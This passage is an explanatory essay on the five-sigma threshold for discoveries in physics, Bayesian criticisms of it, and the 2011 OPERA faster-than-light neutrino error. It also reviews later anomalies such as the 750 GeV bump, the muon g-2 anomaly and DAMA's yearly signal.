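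The count of 31 in the second data set is 5.3σ too high for the background and about 8σ too low for the predicted signal, so it does not show that only background is present. Cousins says in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* that physicists in this position would question both hypotheses.

Lyons offers the example as a simplified version of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Cousins reserves that name for tests in which the new theory leaves the size of the effect open, as most do. In that case the analyst needs an effect-size prior. If its width, τ, is much larger than the measurement uncertainty, σ_tot, the Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis is roughly

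(τ/σ_tot) × e^(−z²/2)

where z is the number of sigma. Four times as much data typically halves σ_tot, so if the result stays at 5σ, the Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis doubles. With enough data, a result at any fixed number of sigma will favour the null hypothesis. The reason is that a 5σ result from a very precise experiment lies very close to zero, while most of the effect sizes that seemed possible beforehand were much larger, and the data have ruled those out.

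The statistician Harold Jeffreys described in the 1930s how p-values and Bayes factors behave differently. Dennis Lindley showed in 1957 how extreme the disagreement could become. Maurice Bartlett replied that year that the Bayes factor depends on τ, the width of the prior distribution for the size of the effect, which makes the result much more arbitrary.

Cousins gives the example of a 1980s search for a decay of the neutral kaon into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model in effect forbids this decay, so finding it would have revealed a new force. Earlier experiments had ruled out rates above one in 10⁸, and the new one was designed to detect rates as low as one in 10¹². Cousins personally gave the new force a probability of about 1% and thought it might produce the decay at any rate up to 10⁻⁸, which makes τ about 10,000 times σ_tot. By the formula, a 4σ result would have favoured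 the null hypothesis by about 3 to 1. A 5σ result would have favoured the new force by about 27 to 1, raising its probability from 1% to only about 21%. These figures are rough because they depend on the shape of the prior as well as its width.

Lyons concludes that the threshold ought to rise with the amount of data, but sees no obvious way to do this. Bayes factors would adjust for the amount of data automatically if physicists could agree on τ, the width of the prior on the effect's size. Statisticians have proposed several standard ways to choose τ, but Cousins finds no consensus on which to use.

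After the Higgs announcement, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan relayed a question to fellow Bayesians from Lindley, whose paper was by then 55 years old: why did the physicists demand such extreme evidence? To a Bayesian, a very high threshold makes sense if the claim is very improbable or a false announcement would do great harm, but most physicists expected the Higgs boson to exist. Cousins partly answers the question in his account of the search. Unknown physics could plausibly have left no Higgs boson for the experiments to see, and the search was so famous that a false claim would have been damaging. By the earlier calculation, prior odds of 1 to 1 and a trial factor of 100 would justify about 4.3σ, so 5σ left a modest margin for errors in the analysis.

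### In defence of a fixed rule

Lyons has also argued for a fixed rule. In *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, he and Thomas Junk call the choice of 5σ arbitrary but argue that competing teams need to share a threshold set in advance. Otherwise, "credit for discoveries will go to those with the lowest standards". This is a serious problem for a graded scale. If an expected effect needs 3σ and a surprising one needs 7σ, a team that wants to announce first has a strong incentive to argue that its effect was expected.

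Junk and Lyons also mention some practical benefits of the 5σ rule. A 5σ result makes chance an implausible explanation, so physicists can concentrate on looking for systematic errors. It usually comes with enough data to divide into parts, so they can check whether the effect appears in every part where it should. The rule also encourages them to build experiments sensitive enough to settle the question.

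A fixed margin can also allow for searches that nobody has counted. In Science 2.0's *Demystifying Five-Sigma Criterion Part III*, Dorigo estimates that the thousand or so active physicists in a team like ATLAS or CMS may create tens or even hundreds of thousands of chances for a fluke in a few years. He concludes that a 4σ or 5σ effect is quite likely to arise by chance. But 100,000 independent chances would produce about three flukes of 4σ on average, while the probability of even one at 5σ is only about 3%. On these figures, a 5σ threshold would largely guard against flukes from uncounted searches.

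Dorigo regrets that science writers made the rule famous. *In defense of five standard deviations* (2013), a blog post written in reply, praises the writers for explaining the rule. Dorigo accepts in his 2016 seminar that conventions can be useful if physicists remember the reasons for them.

Cousins thinks experienced physicists don't apply the five-sigma rule automatically, but informally consider their prior beliefs, the measured size of the effect and the consequences of being wrong. Dorigo's recollection of the Higgs search supports this. He says the December 2011 hints convinced most experienced experimenters, six months before either team claimed 5σ. In *Statistics for Searches at the LHC*, Cowan (2013) likewise distinguishes rejecting the background-only hypothesis from believing in a discovery, which also depends on how plausible the phenomenon is and how far physicists trust the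 statistical model.

The five-sigma rule may mostly control when physicists can use the word "discovery". Lyons reports that journals are very reluctant to print it in a title, abstract or conclusion below 5σ, while by convention a team can claim "evidence" at 3σ. He suggests that physicists could give up the yes-or-no verdict and publish only the local and global p-values. The difference between 4.9σ and 5.0σ would then matter less, and the difference between 5σ and 8σ would be easier to see. But he doubts that physicists would accept this, because they want a definite answer about whether something is a discovery.

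### Whether anyone has adopted a graded scale

Physicists have not adopted Lyons's scale. Even for effects that the Standard Model predicted, they have kept collecting data until they reached 5σ. They did so for single top quarks and for a rare decay of the B_s meson into two muons, although Lyons thought 3σ would be enough for either. Cousins notes that hardly anyone believed the null hypothesis in these cases, and that physicists were more interested in whether the measured rates agreed with the theory.

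The 2026 proposal by Grosso, Lyons and colleagues is simpler than Lyons's 2013 scale. It would set the same threshold for every claim of new physics, so a claim of faster-than-light neutrinos would need no more sigma than a claim of an unremarkable new particle. It also leaves open whether analyses dominated by systematic errors should face an extra penalty. Physicists would still have to use their judgement to adjust for how surprising a claim is and for systematic errors.

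## The faster-than-light neutrinos of 2011

Lyons set his highest threshold, more than 8σ, for faster-than-light neutrinos, a claim physicists had recently had to judge. In September 2011 the OPERA team announced that neutrinos from CERN were reaching its detector in Italy about 60 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. The result had a significance of 6σ, but it was wrong, mainly because an optical fibre was not fully screwed in.

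Neutrinos are almost massless particles that rarely interact with matter, so a beam of them can pass through hundreds of kilometres of rock. According to relativity, they should travel slightly slower than light. At the energies OPERA studied, the expected difference is less than 1 part in 10¹⁹, far too small to measure.

### How OPERA timed the neutrinos

OPERA's detector stood in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in central Italy. The team had built it to detect neutrinos changing from one type into another, and the speed measurement was a side project. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how the measurement worked.

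At CERN, an accelerator fired protons at a graphite target in pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds. The collisions produced short-lived particles, which flew down a 1,000-metre tunnel and decayed into neutrinos. The neutrinos then crossed 730 km of the Earth's crust to Gran Sasso. Light would cover that distance in about 2.44 milliseconds, so a lead of 60 ns, or about 18 metres, means a speed about 25 parts per million above that of light. The team surveyed the distance to within 20 cm, which adds an error of only 0.7 ns.

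Synchronising the clocks was harder. Ordinary GPS receivers at the two sites would have agreed only to about 100 ns, so in 2008 the team installed a matched pair of better receivers, one at each site, each with a caesium atomic clock. Both receivers compared their clocks with the same satellites, so errors in the satellite signals largely cancelled. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the pair. In 2011 its German counterpart checked them with portable equipment and found a difference of 2.3 ns, which the team corrected for.

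These clocks gave the time at the surface, but the detector was deep underground. Every millisecond, the timing system at Gran Sasso sent a pulse of light down an 8.3 km fibre to OPERA's master clock, which passed the time on to the electronics that recorded each neutrino. The team had to measure the delay at every step and allow for it:

| Step | Delay (ns) | Stated error (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| CERN: control room to the proton timing equipment | 10,085 | 2 |
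| CERN: protons passing a sensor to the recorded signal | 580 | 5 |
| Gran Sasso: surface clock through the fibre to the master clock | 40,996 | 1 |
| Gran Sasso: master clock to the detector's electronics | 4,263 | 1 |
| Gran Sasso: neutrino collision to the electronic signal | 59.6 | about 4 |

To measure the delay in a long fibre, A, the team used a spare fibre, B. They first sent signals down both and measured the difference in arrival times, A − B. Then they sent a signal down A and back up B, which gave the sum, A + B. Together, the two measurements gave both delays. The team checked the result by carrying a caesium clock from one end to the other, and the two methods agreed.

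There remained the problem that nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. It could have been any proton in a pulse 10,500 ns long. The team recorded the shape of each proton pulse and added together the shapes of all the pulses that had led to a detected neutrino. This gave a curve, w(t), for the relative probability that a neutrino set out at time t within the pulse. They then shifted all the neutrino arrival times by the same amount, δt, and looked for the shift that made the following product as large as possible:

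L(δt) = w(t₁ + δt) × w(t₂ + δt) × w(t₃ + δt) × …

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the arrival times, measured as if the neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light, so the best value of δt is how much sooner they arrived than light would have. With 16,111 neutrinos, the edges and bumps of the curve determined δt to within 6.9 ns. The team also ran the fit on 100 simulated data sets with a known shift and recovered that shift to within 0.3 ns.

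### The blind analysis and the November test

The team did the first analysis blind, so its members could not see the true result while they were still choosing their methods. They deliberately used 2006 settings and left out several known delays. The neutrinos then appeared to arrive 1,048.5 ns early, a lead that was absurdly large and did not reveal whether they were really early or late. After finishing the calibrations, the team applied corrections totalling −987.8 ns, which left a lead of 60.7 ± 6.9 (statistical) ± 7.4 (systematic) ns. The combined error is 10.1 ns, which makes the lead a 6σ result.

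Blinding prevented the team from steering the result towards or away from the speed of light, but it didn't protect against a wrong calibration. The list of corrections omitted the 8.3 km fibre, for which the team was still using the delay it had measured in 2006 and 2007.

The team's other checks had a similar weakness. The lead was about the same by day and by night, in summer and in other seasons, and in 2009, 2010 and 2011. Each check compares one part of the data with another, and a constant timing error shifts both parts equally.

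In November 2011 the team published a revised analysis, with a lead of 57.8 ± 7.8 (stat.) +8.3/−5.9 (sys.) ns and a significance of 6.2σ. It also reported a new test, prompted by some physicists' concern that the fit to the long pulses might be at fault. For two weeks CERN sent protons in bunches 3 ns long and 524 ns apart, so the team could match each neutrino to its bunch without a fit. Twenty usable neutrinos were enough to measure the average lead to within a few nanoseconds, and it was again about 60 ns.

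This ruled out a mistake in the pulse shapes or the statistics. But the new neutrinos had passed through the same detector, and the team had timed them with the same fibre and master clock. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) pointed out that most of the suspected systematic errors would shift the travel time, so an experiment with a single fixed distance could not settle whether the neutrinos were faster than light. If they were, their lead would be smaller over a shorter distance, whereas a clock error would stay the same. *Interpreting OPERA results on superluminal neutrino* (2011) likewise suggested that finding a lead less than half of OPERA's would rule out a large class of unknown errors.

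### Why physicists doubted the result

An earlier experiment in the United States, MINOS, had also found neutrinos arriving slightly early, by 51 ± 29 parts per million. That is less than 1.8σ, so it gave OPERA little support. The largest uncertainty in the MINOS measurement came from the delay in an optical cable that carried GPS time down to the detector.

There was also strong evidence against OPERA's result. In 1987 detectors picked up neutrinos from a supernova about 160,000 light years away, within hours of the first light from the explosion. If they had travelled faster than light by OPERA's figure of 25 parts per million, they would have arrived about four years early. The supernova limits any excess speed to about 2 parts in a billion, less than a ten-thousandth of OPERA's figure.

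The supernova neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so both results could be right if only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light. The effect would then have to grow rapidly with energy. OPERA saw no sign of this when it divided its neutrinos into two groups, averaging 14 and 43 GeV, although the difference in how early the two groups arrived was uncertain by 26 ns.

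Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, found an objection that applied at OPERA's own energies. A charged particle that travels through water faster than light does in water gives off light, known as Cherenkov radiation. Neutrinos have no charge, but they feel the weak nuclear force, and through it a neutrino travelling faster than light in a vacuum should emit pairs of electrons and positrons. Each pair would carry away about three quarters of the neutrino's energy. The rate of loss rises with the sixth power of the energy, so energetic neutrinos would slow their losses only after giving up most of what they had. Cohen and Glashow's approximate formula is

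1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/E_T⁵

where E₀ is the energy at the start, E is the energy on arrival, and E_T is about 12.5 GeV for OPERA's distance and claimed speed. A neutrino that set out with 20 GeV would arrive with 12.3 GeV, and one that set out with 40 GeV would arrive with 12.5 GeV. Hardly any should arrive with more. But OPERA had detected thousands of neutrinos above that limit, so its energy measurements contradicted its speed measurement.

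Cohen and Glashow also used neutrinos that the IceCube detector recorded at the South Pole. Some still had energies above 100 TeV (100,000 GeV) after travelling at least 500 km. In their theory, this limits any excess over the speed of light to about a three-millionth of the excess OPERA reported.

They assume that energy and momentum are conserved in the usual way and that the excess speed changes little over OPERA's range of energies. A theorist could avoid the conclusion by giving up one of these assumptions. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* discusses such loopholes, but a theory that needs one deserves lower prior odds than a theory that doesn't.

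### Two tests by a neighbouring experiment

ICARUS, a detector containing 760 tonnes of liquid argon, was in the same laboratory and received the same beam. Its team first looked for the predicted loss of energy. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2011), in *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos*, simulated the neutrinos' journey in detail, because Cohen and Glashow's formula treats the loss as gradual when it would really happen in a few large steps. They compared what ICARUS recorded with what each theory predicted:

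| | Observed | Expected at light speed | Expected at OPERA's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino collisions that produced a muon | 308 | 315 | 98 |
| Such collisions depositing over 25 GeV | 25 | 18 | fewer than 0.000001 |
| Electron–positron pairs from the beam | 0 | 0 | 7.4 million |

This test depended on Cohen and Glashow's theory because it did not measure the neutrinos' speed directly. But an error in timing the neutrinos' flight could not have produced its result.

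ICARUS then measured the speed directly, using seven neutrinos from the short bunches of autumn 2011. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found that the neutrinos arrived 0.3 ± 4.9 (stat.) ± 9.0 (sys.) ns earlier than light would have. If the errors are independent, this differs from OPERA's November result by about 4σ.

OPERA and ICARUS shared the GPS link between the laboratories and CERN's measurement of the protons. But ICARUS had its own detector timing, and its team remeasured the delay from the surface in December 2011. The disagreement between the two results therefore suggested that the fault lay in equipment that only OPERA used.

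### A fibre and a fast clock

By the time ICARUS published its speed measurement in March 2012, the OPERA team had already found the fault. The physicist Strassler (2012) says in *OPERA*, an account of the investigation, that the team spent the autumn of 2011 checking the data analysis and the relativity calculations, and turned to the timing equipment only in December. From 6 to 8 December the team remeasured the delay from the surface to the master clock, for the first time since 2007. The delay had grown from about 41,000 ns to about 41,075 ns. Within days they noticed that the fibre was not fully screwed into the box that converted its light into an electrical signal. When they tightened it, the delay returned to its old value.

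An incoming pulse of light made a voltage in the box build up over about 100 ns, and OPERA's master clock registered the pulse when the voltage reached 5 volts. With the fibre out of place, less light entered the box, so the voltage rose more slowly and the clock registered each pulse about 73 ns late. The gap itself was far too small to cause this delay, since light covers 22 metres in 73 ns. The late pulses set the master clock behind the correct time, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

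The team found a second fault that worked in the opposite direction. The master clock synchronised itself every 0.6 seconds but gained 74 ns by the end of each cycle. Neutrinos that arrived near the end of a cycle therefore got a time stamp that was too late, which offset part of the fibre's effect.

Strassler notes that the team was unlucky. Because of the timing of CERN's beam, most neutrinos arrived early in the cycle, before the clock had gained much, and those in the short bunches arrived earlier still. If the neutrinos in the main run had been spread evenly over the cycle, the clock error would have reduced their measured lead by 37 ns on average, to only about half the lead in the November test. The two results would then have disagreed, and the team would have known that something was wrong.

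### How cosmic rays dated the fault

The team still had to find out when the fibre had come loose. A photograph from October 2011, taken for another purpose, showed the fibre in the wrong position shortly before the short-bunch test, but nobody could find an earlier one. Evidence of when it happened came from LVD, a detector about 160 metres away built to detect neutrinos from supernovae.

Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce muons, heavier relatives of the electron that can travel a long way through rock. The rock is unusually thin on one side of the Gran Sasso laboratory, and occasionally a muon comes through it almost horizontally, crosses OPERA and reaches LVD about half a microsecond later. Physicists can use these muons to compare the two detectors' clocks without relying on CERN's beam or the distance to CERN. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of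 a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found 306 of them in about 1,200 days of shared data between 2007 and March 2012. The teams had originally looked at events in both detectors to study large cosmic-ray showers.

The measured time differences varied by about 74 ns from muon to muon, so dating the fault required averaging over many muons. From August 2008 to December 2011, OPERA's time was shifted by 73 ± 9 ns compared with the periods before and after. LVD's three clocks had agreed with each other throughout, so the shift had to be in OPERA. All the neutrino data came from 2009 to 2011, within the faulty period, which explains why the result had looked so steady from year to year.

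The muon data also allowed a more detailed test of the explanation. If the fibre and the clock had both caused the error, it should have depended on when in the 0.6-second cycle a muon arrived, and it should have followed one line before the repair and a different line after it. The muon data agreed with both lines, and the same model correctly predicted the apparent lead in both sets of neutrino data. Strassler (2012), in *How LVD Helped Solve OPERA's Mystery*, asks why the OPERA team had not made the comparison with LVD before announcing its result.

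The team then corrected its neutrino measurements. The main data gave a lead of 6.5 ± 7.4 (stat.) +8.3/−8.0 (sys.) ns, which is consistent with the speed of light. The short-bunch data gave −1.9 ± 3.7 ns, excluding systematic errors. The correction to the main data was about 51 ns, so the fast clock had offset roughly 22 ns of the fibre's 73 ns error.

In May 2012 CERN provided another two weeks of short bunches. By then the OPERA team had installed a faster converter box and was monitoring the fibre's delay and the clock's frequency. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) report the outcome in a second paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*.

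| Measurement | Lead over light (ns) | Statistical error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA, September 2011 | 60.7 | ±6.9 | ±7.4 |
| OPERA, November 2011 | 57.8 | ±7.8 | +8.3/−5.9 |
| ICARUS, short bunches of 2011 | 0.3 | ±4.9 | ±9.0 |
| OPERA, corrected 2011 result | 6.5 | ±7.4 | +8.3/−8.0 |
| OPERA, May 2012 | 0.6 | ±0.4 | ±3.0 |

### The limit that a possible fault puts on the evidence

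OPERA correctly calculated its 6σ significance from the errors the team had listed. The team had listed the fibre's delay with an uncertainty of 1 ns, but the value was wrong by about 73 ns. Outside critics had mostly suspected the timing of the protons at CERN, which was the largest item on the list. Even a general safety margin that quadrupled the total systematic error would have left the result at 2σ.

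The possibility of a hidden fault limits the Bayes factor in favor of faster-than-light neutrinos, however small the p-value. If f is the probability that an unnoticed fault would produce data like OPERA's when neutrinos don't exceed the speed of light, the Bayes factor can be at most 1/f.

At Z sigma, the Bayes factor of e^(Z²/2) for an exact prediction then falls to roughly

1 / (e^(−Z²/2) + f)

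Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000 and f is 1%:

| Significance | Bayes factor if no fault is possible | Probability of the claim | Bayes factor if f = 1% | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 90 | 0.009% | 47 | 0.005% |
| 5σ | 270,000 | 21% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 6σ | 66 million | 98.5% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 8σ | 79 trillion | almost 100% | 100 | 0.01% |

If there is a 1% chance of a fault, the odds are 10,000 to 1 against faster-than-light neutrinos, although a naive reading of 6σ makes them almost certain. With that chance of a fault, raising the significance beyond about 4σ barely changes the odds. If OPERA had collected neutrinos indefinitely, its statistical error would have shrunk towards zero and the significance of its September result would have risen to 8.2σ. The result would then have passed Lyons's threshold even though the fibre was still loose.

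The naive column is too favorable to the claim, because no established theory had predicted a lead of 60 ns. But 1% may also be too high for f if it is the probability of any fault, since many faults would produce a different shift. If the size of the shift is about equally uncertain under the claim and under the possible faults, these two corrections roughly cancel and the limit stays near 100.

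The value of f is a judgement. Strassler (2012), in *Everybody's a Critic*, says that almost all his colleagues gave the result very low odds, partly because most experiments with a shocking result turn out to be wrong. *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science* (2012) also says that physicists often trace striking results to an unknown bias. Both remarks describe only the results that made news, so they don't give f directly, which should also include all the careful measurements that found nothing odd. Most shocking results can be wrong even if faults are rare, as long as real discoveries of that kind are rarer still.

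The exact value of f matters less than how it compares with the prior odds. If f were 1 in 10,000, the odds would still be 100 to 1 against the claim. The claim would be more likely than not only if the probability of a fault of this kind were below about one in a million, and no one could reasonably say that about a timing chain with this many parts.

Physicists can raise the limit by ruling out faults. Suppose that 0.4 of the 1 percentage point came from the pulse shapes and the fit, and 0.6 from the timing equipment. The November test removed the first part, which would raise the limit only from 100 to about 170. Independent experiments would raise it much faster. If each contributed a factor of 100, three would bring faster-than-light neutrinos to even odds, and four would bring them to 100 to 1 in favour.

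## What became of other anomalies in physics

The OPERA team found its loose fibre within months of announcing the result. Most anomalies take longer to resolve, and physicists have never found the cause of some. The share of anomalies of 3σ or more that turn out to be real is hard to estimate because it depends on which anomalies one counts.

### How often repeated measurements disagree

The largest count covers measurements in general. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities, including 8,469 from particle physics. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, x₁ ± u₁ and x₂ ± u₂, Bailey calculated how many combined sigma separated them:

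z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If the error bars were accurate and errors followed a bell curve, very few pairs would be far apart. The real figures are much higher:

| | More than 3σ apart | More than 5σ apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Particle physics, stable particles only | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Medical research | 7.4% | 2.0% |
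| Laboratories measuring the same sample or standard | 23% | 12% |

In particle physics, 5σ disagreements are about 40,000 times as common as they would be on a bell curve. They are only about three times rarer than 3σ disagreements, whereas on a bell curve they would be nearly 5,000 times rarer.

Selective publication can't explain this. By Bailey's estimate, journals would have to reject millions of studies to produce one false 5σ result if errors followed a bell curve. Leaving out measurements made before 2000 also makes little difference. Bailey's explanation is that large mistakes are rarer than small ones, but not nearly as rare as a bell curve implies, and that researchers can make only a few independent checks. A German metrology institute, for example, measured the gravitational constant and got a value 50σ from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the problem to a plausible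 but wrong assumption about one component.

These figures give a rough check on the 1% chance of a hidden fault assumed earlier for OPERA. If 2.4% of pairs disagree by more than 5σ, and the two measurements in each pair are equally likely to be at fault, about 1.2% of measurements are wrong by that much. For stable particles the figure is about 0.35%. This lower figure may be the better guide to a simple measurement, because the worst disagreements in particle physics come from complicated analyses that extract dozens of quantities at once.

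But most of these measurements were not claims of anything new, so they don't show how often such claims survive.

### The missing denominator

Calculating a survival rate would require a list of every anomaly, including those nobody followed up. Particle physicists have part of such a list because they publish searches that find nothing. Junk and Lyons explain that teams work out in advance how small a signal their search could detect, and that a sensitive search that finds nothing is worth publishing because it rules theories out.

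*An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results* (2026) uses 55 such publications from ATLAS and CMS. Each search sets a limit on how strong a new signal could be, and the team calculates beforehand the range where that limit should fall if there is no signal. About 95.4% of limits should fall within the 2σ range. The figure was 95.3% for CMS but 99.2% for ATLAS, probably because ATLAS overestimated its uncertainties. *Evidence for Conservatism in LHC SUSY Searches* (2012) had found a similar shortage of extreme results in early searches for supersymmetry, but *A Meta-analysis of the 8 TeV ATLAS and CMS SUSY Searches* (2014) found at most a marginal shortage in ATLAS's later ones.

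So routine searches at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator, don't seem to produce too many anomalies, at least around 2σ, but this doesn't show how many of those anomalies are real. Cousins says in Symmetry's *New discovery or just another bump* that 800 broad searches will probably produce at least one impressive 3σ bump by chance. If there is nothing new to find, as in Lyons's imagined tests of energy conservation, every such bump is false, and the survival rate is zero however careful the physicists are.

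The published record also leaves out some anomalies. Dorigo describes two bumps that excited physicists in the CDF team in 1996. One, at 110 GeV, had a significance of nearly 4σ. The team did not publish it at the time, and more data never confirmed it.

### Expected and unexpected effects

Dorigo tallied 14 prominent claims from 1994 to 2015 by their approximate significance:

| Claimed significance | Proved true | Proved false |
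|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 2 | 0 |
| 4σ | 0 | 4 |
| 5σ | 4 | 0 |
| 6σ | 0 | 4 |

Science 2.0's *True and false discoveries*, which has an earlier version of the tally, jokes that only odd numbers of sigma can be trusted. The pattern comes from how claims reach the public. Teams usually publish a 3σ effect only if they already expect it to be real, as with the Higgs hints of 2011. When they are looking for an expected particle, they wait for 5σ before announcing a discovery. An unexpected effect may first attract attention at 4σ or 6σ, because nobody is looking for it.

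All six true claims were about things the Standard Model predicted, and none of the eight false ones were. But the list is short, and the top quark and the Higgs boson each appear on it twice. Some unpredicted effects have also turned out to be real. In the 1970s physicists saw an excess of collisions that produced one electron and one muon, and argued for a long time about whether ordinary background could explain it. The excess came from a particle the established theory had not required, the tau, which is a heavier relative of the electron and the muon.

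### The 750 GeV bump

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. *What Makes A Discovery?* (Hooper, 2023) gives local significances of 3.9σ for ATLAS and 3.4σ for CMS. Correcting for the other masses each team had searched reduced these to 2.1σ and 1.6σ.

The two results looked stronger together. The probability of an excess that large arising by chance somewhere in ATLAS's search was about 1.8%, and the probability of CMS seeing a matching excess at the same mass by chance was about 0.03%. Multiplying these gives about 5 in a million, or 4.4σ (Hooper gives 4.6σ, the two-sided figure). Yet Hooper recalls that even the most enthusiastic physicists gave the particle at most a 50% chance of being real. LHC physicists had run thousands of searches, and if the right correction for all of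 them is a factor of 10,000, the probability of such a coincidence rises to about 5%.

In 2016 both teams collected much more data, and the bump disappeared. Hooper knows of no reason to suspect a significant mistake, so the bump is a fairly pure example of a chance fluctuation.

The five-sigma rule worked as intended, since neither team claimed a discovery. But theorists had already written about 500 papers on the supposed new particle. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, argues that physicists should count such episodes as errors too, because they waste much of the effort that a false discovery would. Fowlie says that anomalies attract wide interest and then vanish every year.

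### When the background is wrong

More data will usually expose a fluctuation but can make a background error look more convincing. In 2011 CDF reported a 4σ bump at 145 GeV in collisions that had also produced a W boson. According to Dorigo, the bump grew as data accumulated, as a real signal would. Physicists later traced it to two sources of background that the team had not described correctly.

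Several teams can also make similar errors. In 2003 four experiments reported a pentaquark, a particle made of four quarks and an antiquark, called the Θ⁺ (theta-plus). Their significances were 4σ to 5σ, and *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) gives 4.6σ for LEPS, one of the four. Six more experiments reported supporting evidence over the next couple of years, and some of the physicists won national prizes. But other experiments, many with far more data, found no sign of the particle. One team repeated its measurement with the same reaction and beam energy, collected many more events and did not find it.

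Ten independent fluctuations of that size would be practically impossible. Junk and Lyons suggest that chance played some part, along with poor background estimates and physicists who could see the effect on the peak while they chose which events to keep. Once the first teams had announced a mass, later teams also knew where a peak ought to be. (Physicists at CERN did discover pentaquarks in 2015, but these were much heavier and contained different quarks.)

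Barlow's *A History of Disasters* (2025) describes an earlier case with the same pattern. In 1967 physicists reported at more than 6σ that the peak of a particle called the A2 was two peaks. Others confirmed the split in 1969, but by 1971 it had disappeared. Barlow blames "creative" selection of data and a bandwagon effect, in which experimenters wanted to see the split and those who didn't see it didn't publish.

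Sometimes a signal is real but is attributed to the wrong source. In March 2014 the BICEP2 team, which ran a telescope at the South Pole, announced a swirling pattern in the polarisation of the oldest light in the universe. Gravitational waves from the first moments after the Big Bang could have produced the pattern, and its significance was about 6σ. But dust in our galaxy produces a similar pattern, and BICEP2 had observed at only one frequency, so the team could not separate the two by colour. In early 2015 the team combined its data with dust measurements from the Planck satellite and found no clear sign of gravitational waves. The 6σ significance had correctly ruled out telescope noise as the explanation.

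A similar problem affected a much weaker anomaly at LHCb, another LHC experiment. The Standard Model predicts that a certain decay of B mesons produces pairs of muons as often as pairs of electrons, so the ratio of the two, called R(K), should be almost exactly 1. In 2021 the LHCb team measured about 0.85, 3.1σ below the prediction. But the team had counted some other particles as electrons. When it corrected for them in December 2022, the ratio agreed with the prediction. Lyons attributes the original result to an overlooked source of background.

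### The mass of the W boson

In 2022 CDF announced the most precise measurement yet of the mass of the W boson. It had stopped collecting data more than ten years earlier, and its result was 7σ above the Standard Model's prediction. ATLAS and CMS have since made their own measurements:

| | Mass (MeV, thousandths of a GeV) |
|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction | 80,357 ± 6 |
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
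| ATLAS, 2024 | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
| CMS, 2024 | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |

If their uncertainties are independent, the CDF and CMS results differ by about 5.4σ, so at least one of the teams has probably made a mistake or underestimated its uncertainty. Most of the evidence suggests the problem is with CDF, because the other two measurements agree with each other and with the theory. But nobody has identified a mistake in the CDF analysis comparable to OPERA's loose fibre.

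### A prediction that moved

A muon behaves like a tiny magnet. Its magnetic strength depends on a number g, which would be exactly 2 if the muon had no other particles to interact with. Short-lived "virtual" particles raise g by about 0.1%, and unknown particles could change it further. An experiment at Brookhaven in the United States found a higher value than theory predicted. The gap grew to about 3.5σ as theorists improved the prediction, according to *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026).

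Fermilab built a new experiment to settle the question. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) announced its final result, which confirmed Brookhaven's value and made the world average more than four times as precise. The new average for (g − 2)/2, the quantity physicists quote, is 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 in units of 10⁻¹¹. The standard prediction from 2020 was 116,591,810 ± 43, which would make the gap 5.8σ.

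By then, however, theorists had revised the prediction. The hardest part to calculate is the effect of virtual quarks, known as hadronic vacuum polarisation. In 2020 theorists estimated it from measurements of collisions between electrons and positrons. For the 2025 estimate they used lattice QCD, which calculates the effect from the theory of quarks by simulating space and time as a grid of points on a supercomputer. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the 2020 estimate as 6,931 ± 40 and the 2025 estimate as 7,132 ± 61, a change of five times the error stated in 2020.

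The new overall prediction is 116,592,033 ± 62, which is 0.6σ below the measurement. If physicists had used the 4σ threshold that Lyons had suggested for this anomaly, they would have announced a discovery that depended on one disputed term in the theory.

The dispute is now between the two ways of calculating that term. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci et al., 2026) reports that its lattice work completely eliminates the gap between experiment and theory. But *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli et al., 2026) finds that for a smaller, related term, the lattice value differs by 4.6σ from estimates based on collision data. That comparison leaves out the recent CMD-3 experiment in Russia, which disagrees with earlier collision experiments. Until physicists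 understand why the collision data disagree, they can't rule out that unknown physics affects the muon's magnetism.

### DAMA's yearly signal

The DAMA collaboration, which works in the same Italian laboratory as OPERA, has claimed since the late 1990s to detect dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. The Earth should move through this material faster in June than in December because of its orbit around the Sun. DAMA's sodium iodide crystals do give off slightly more flashes of light in early summer. Hooper gives the significance as 8.9σ in 2010, and it has since passed 12σ.

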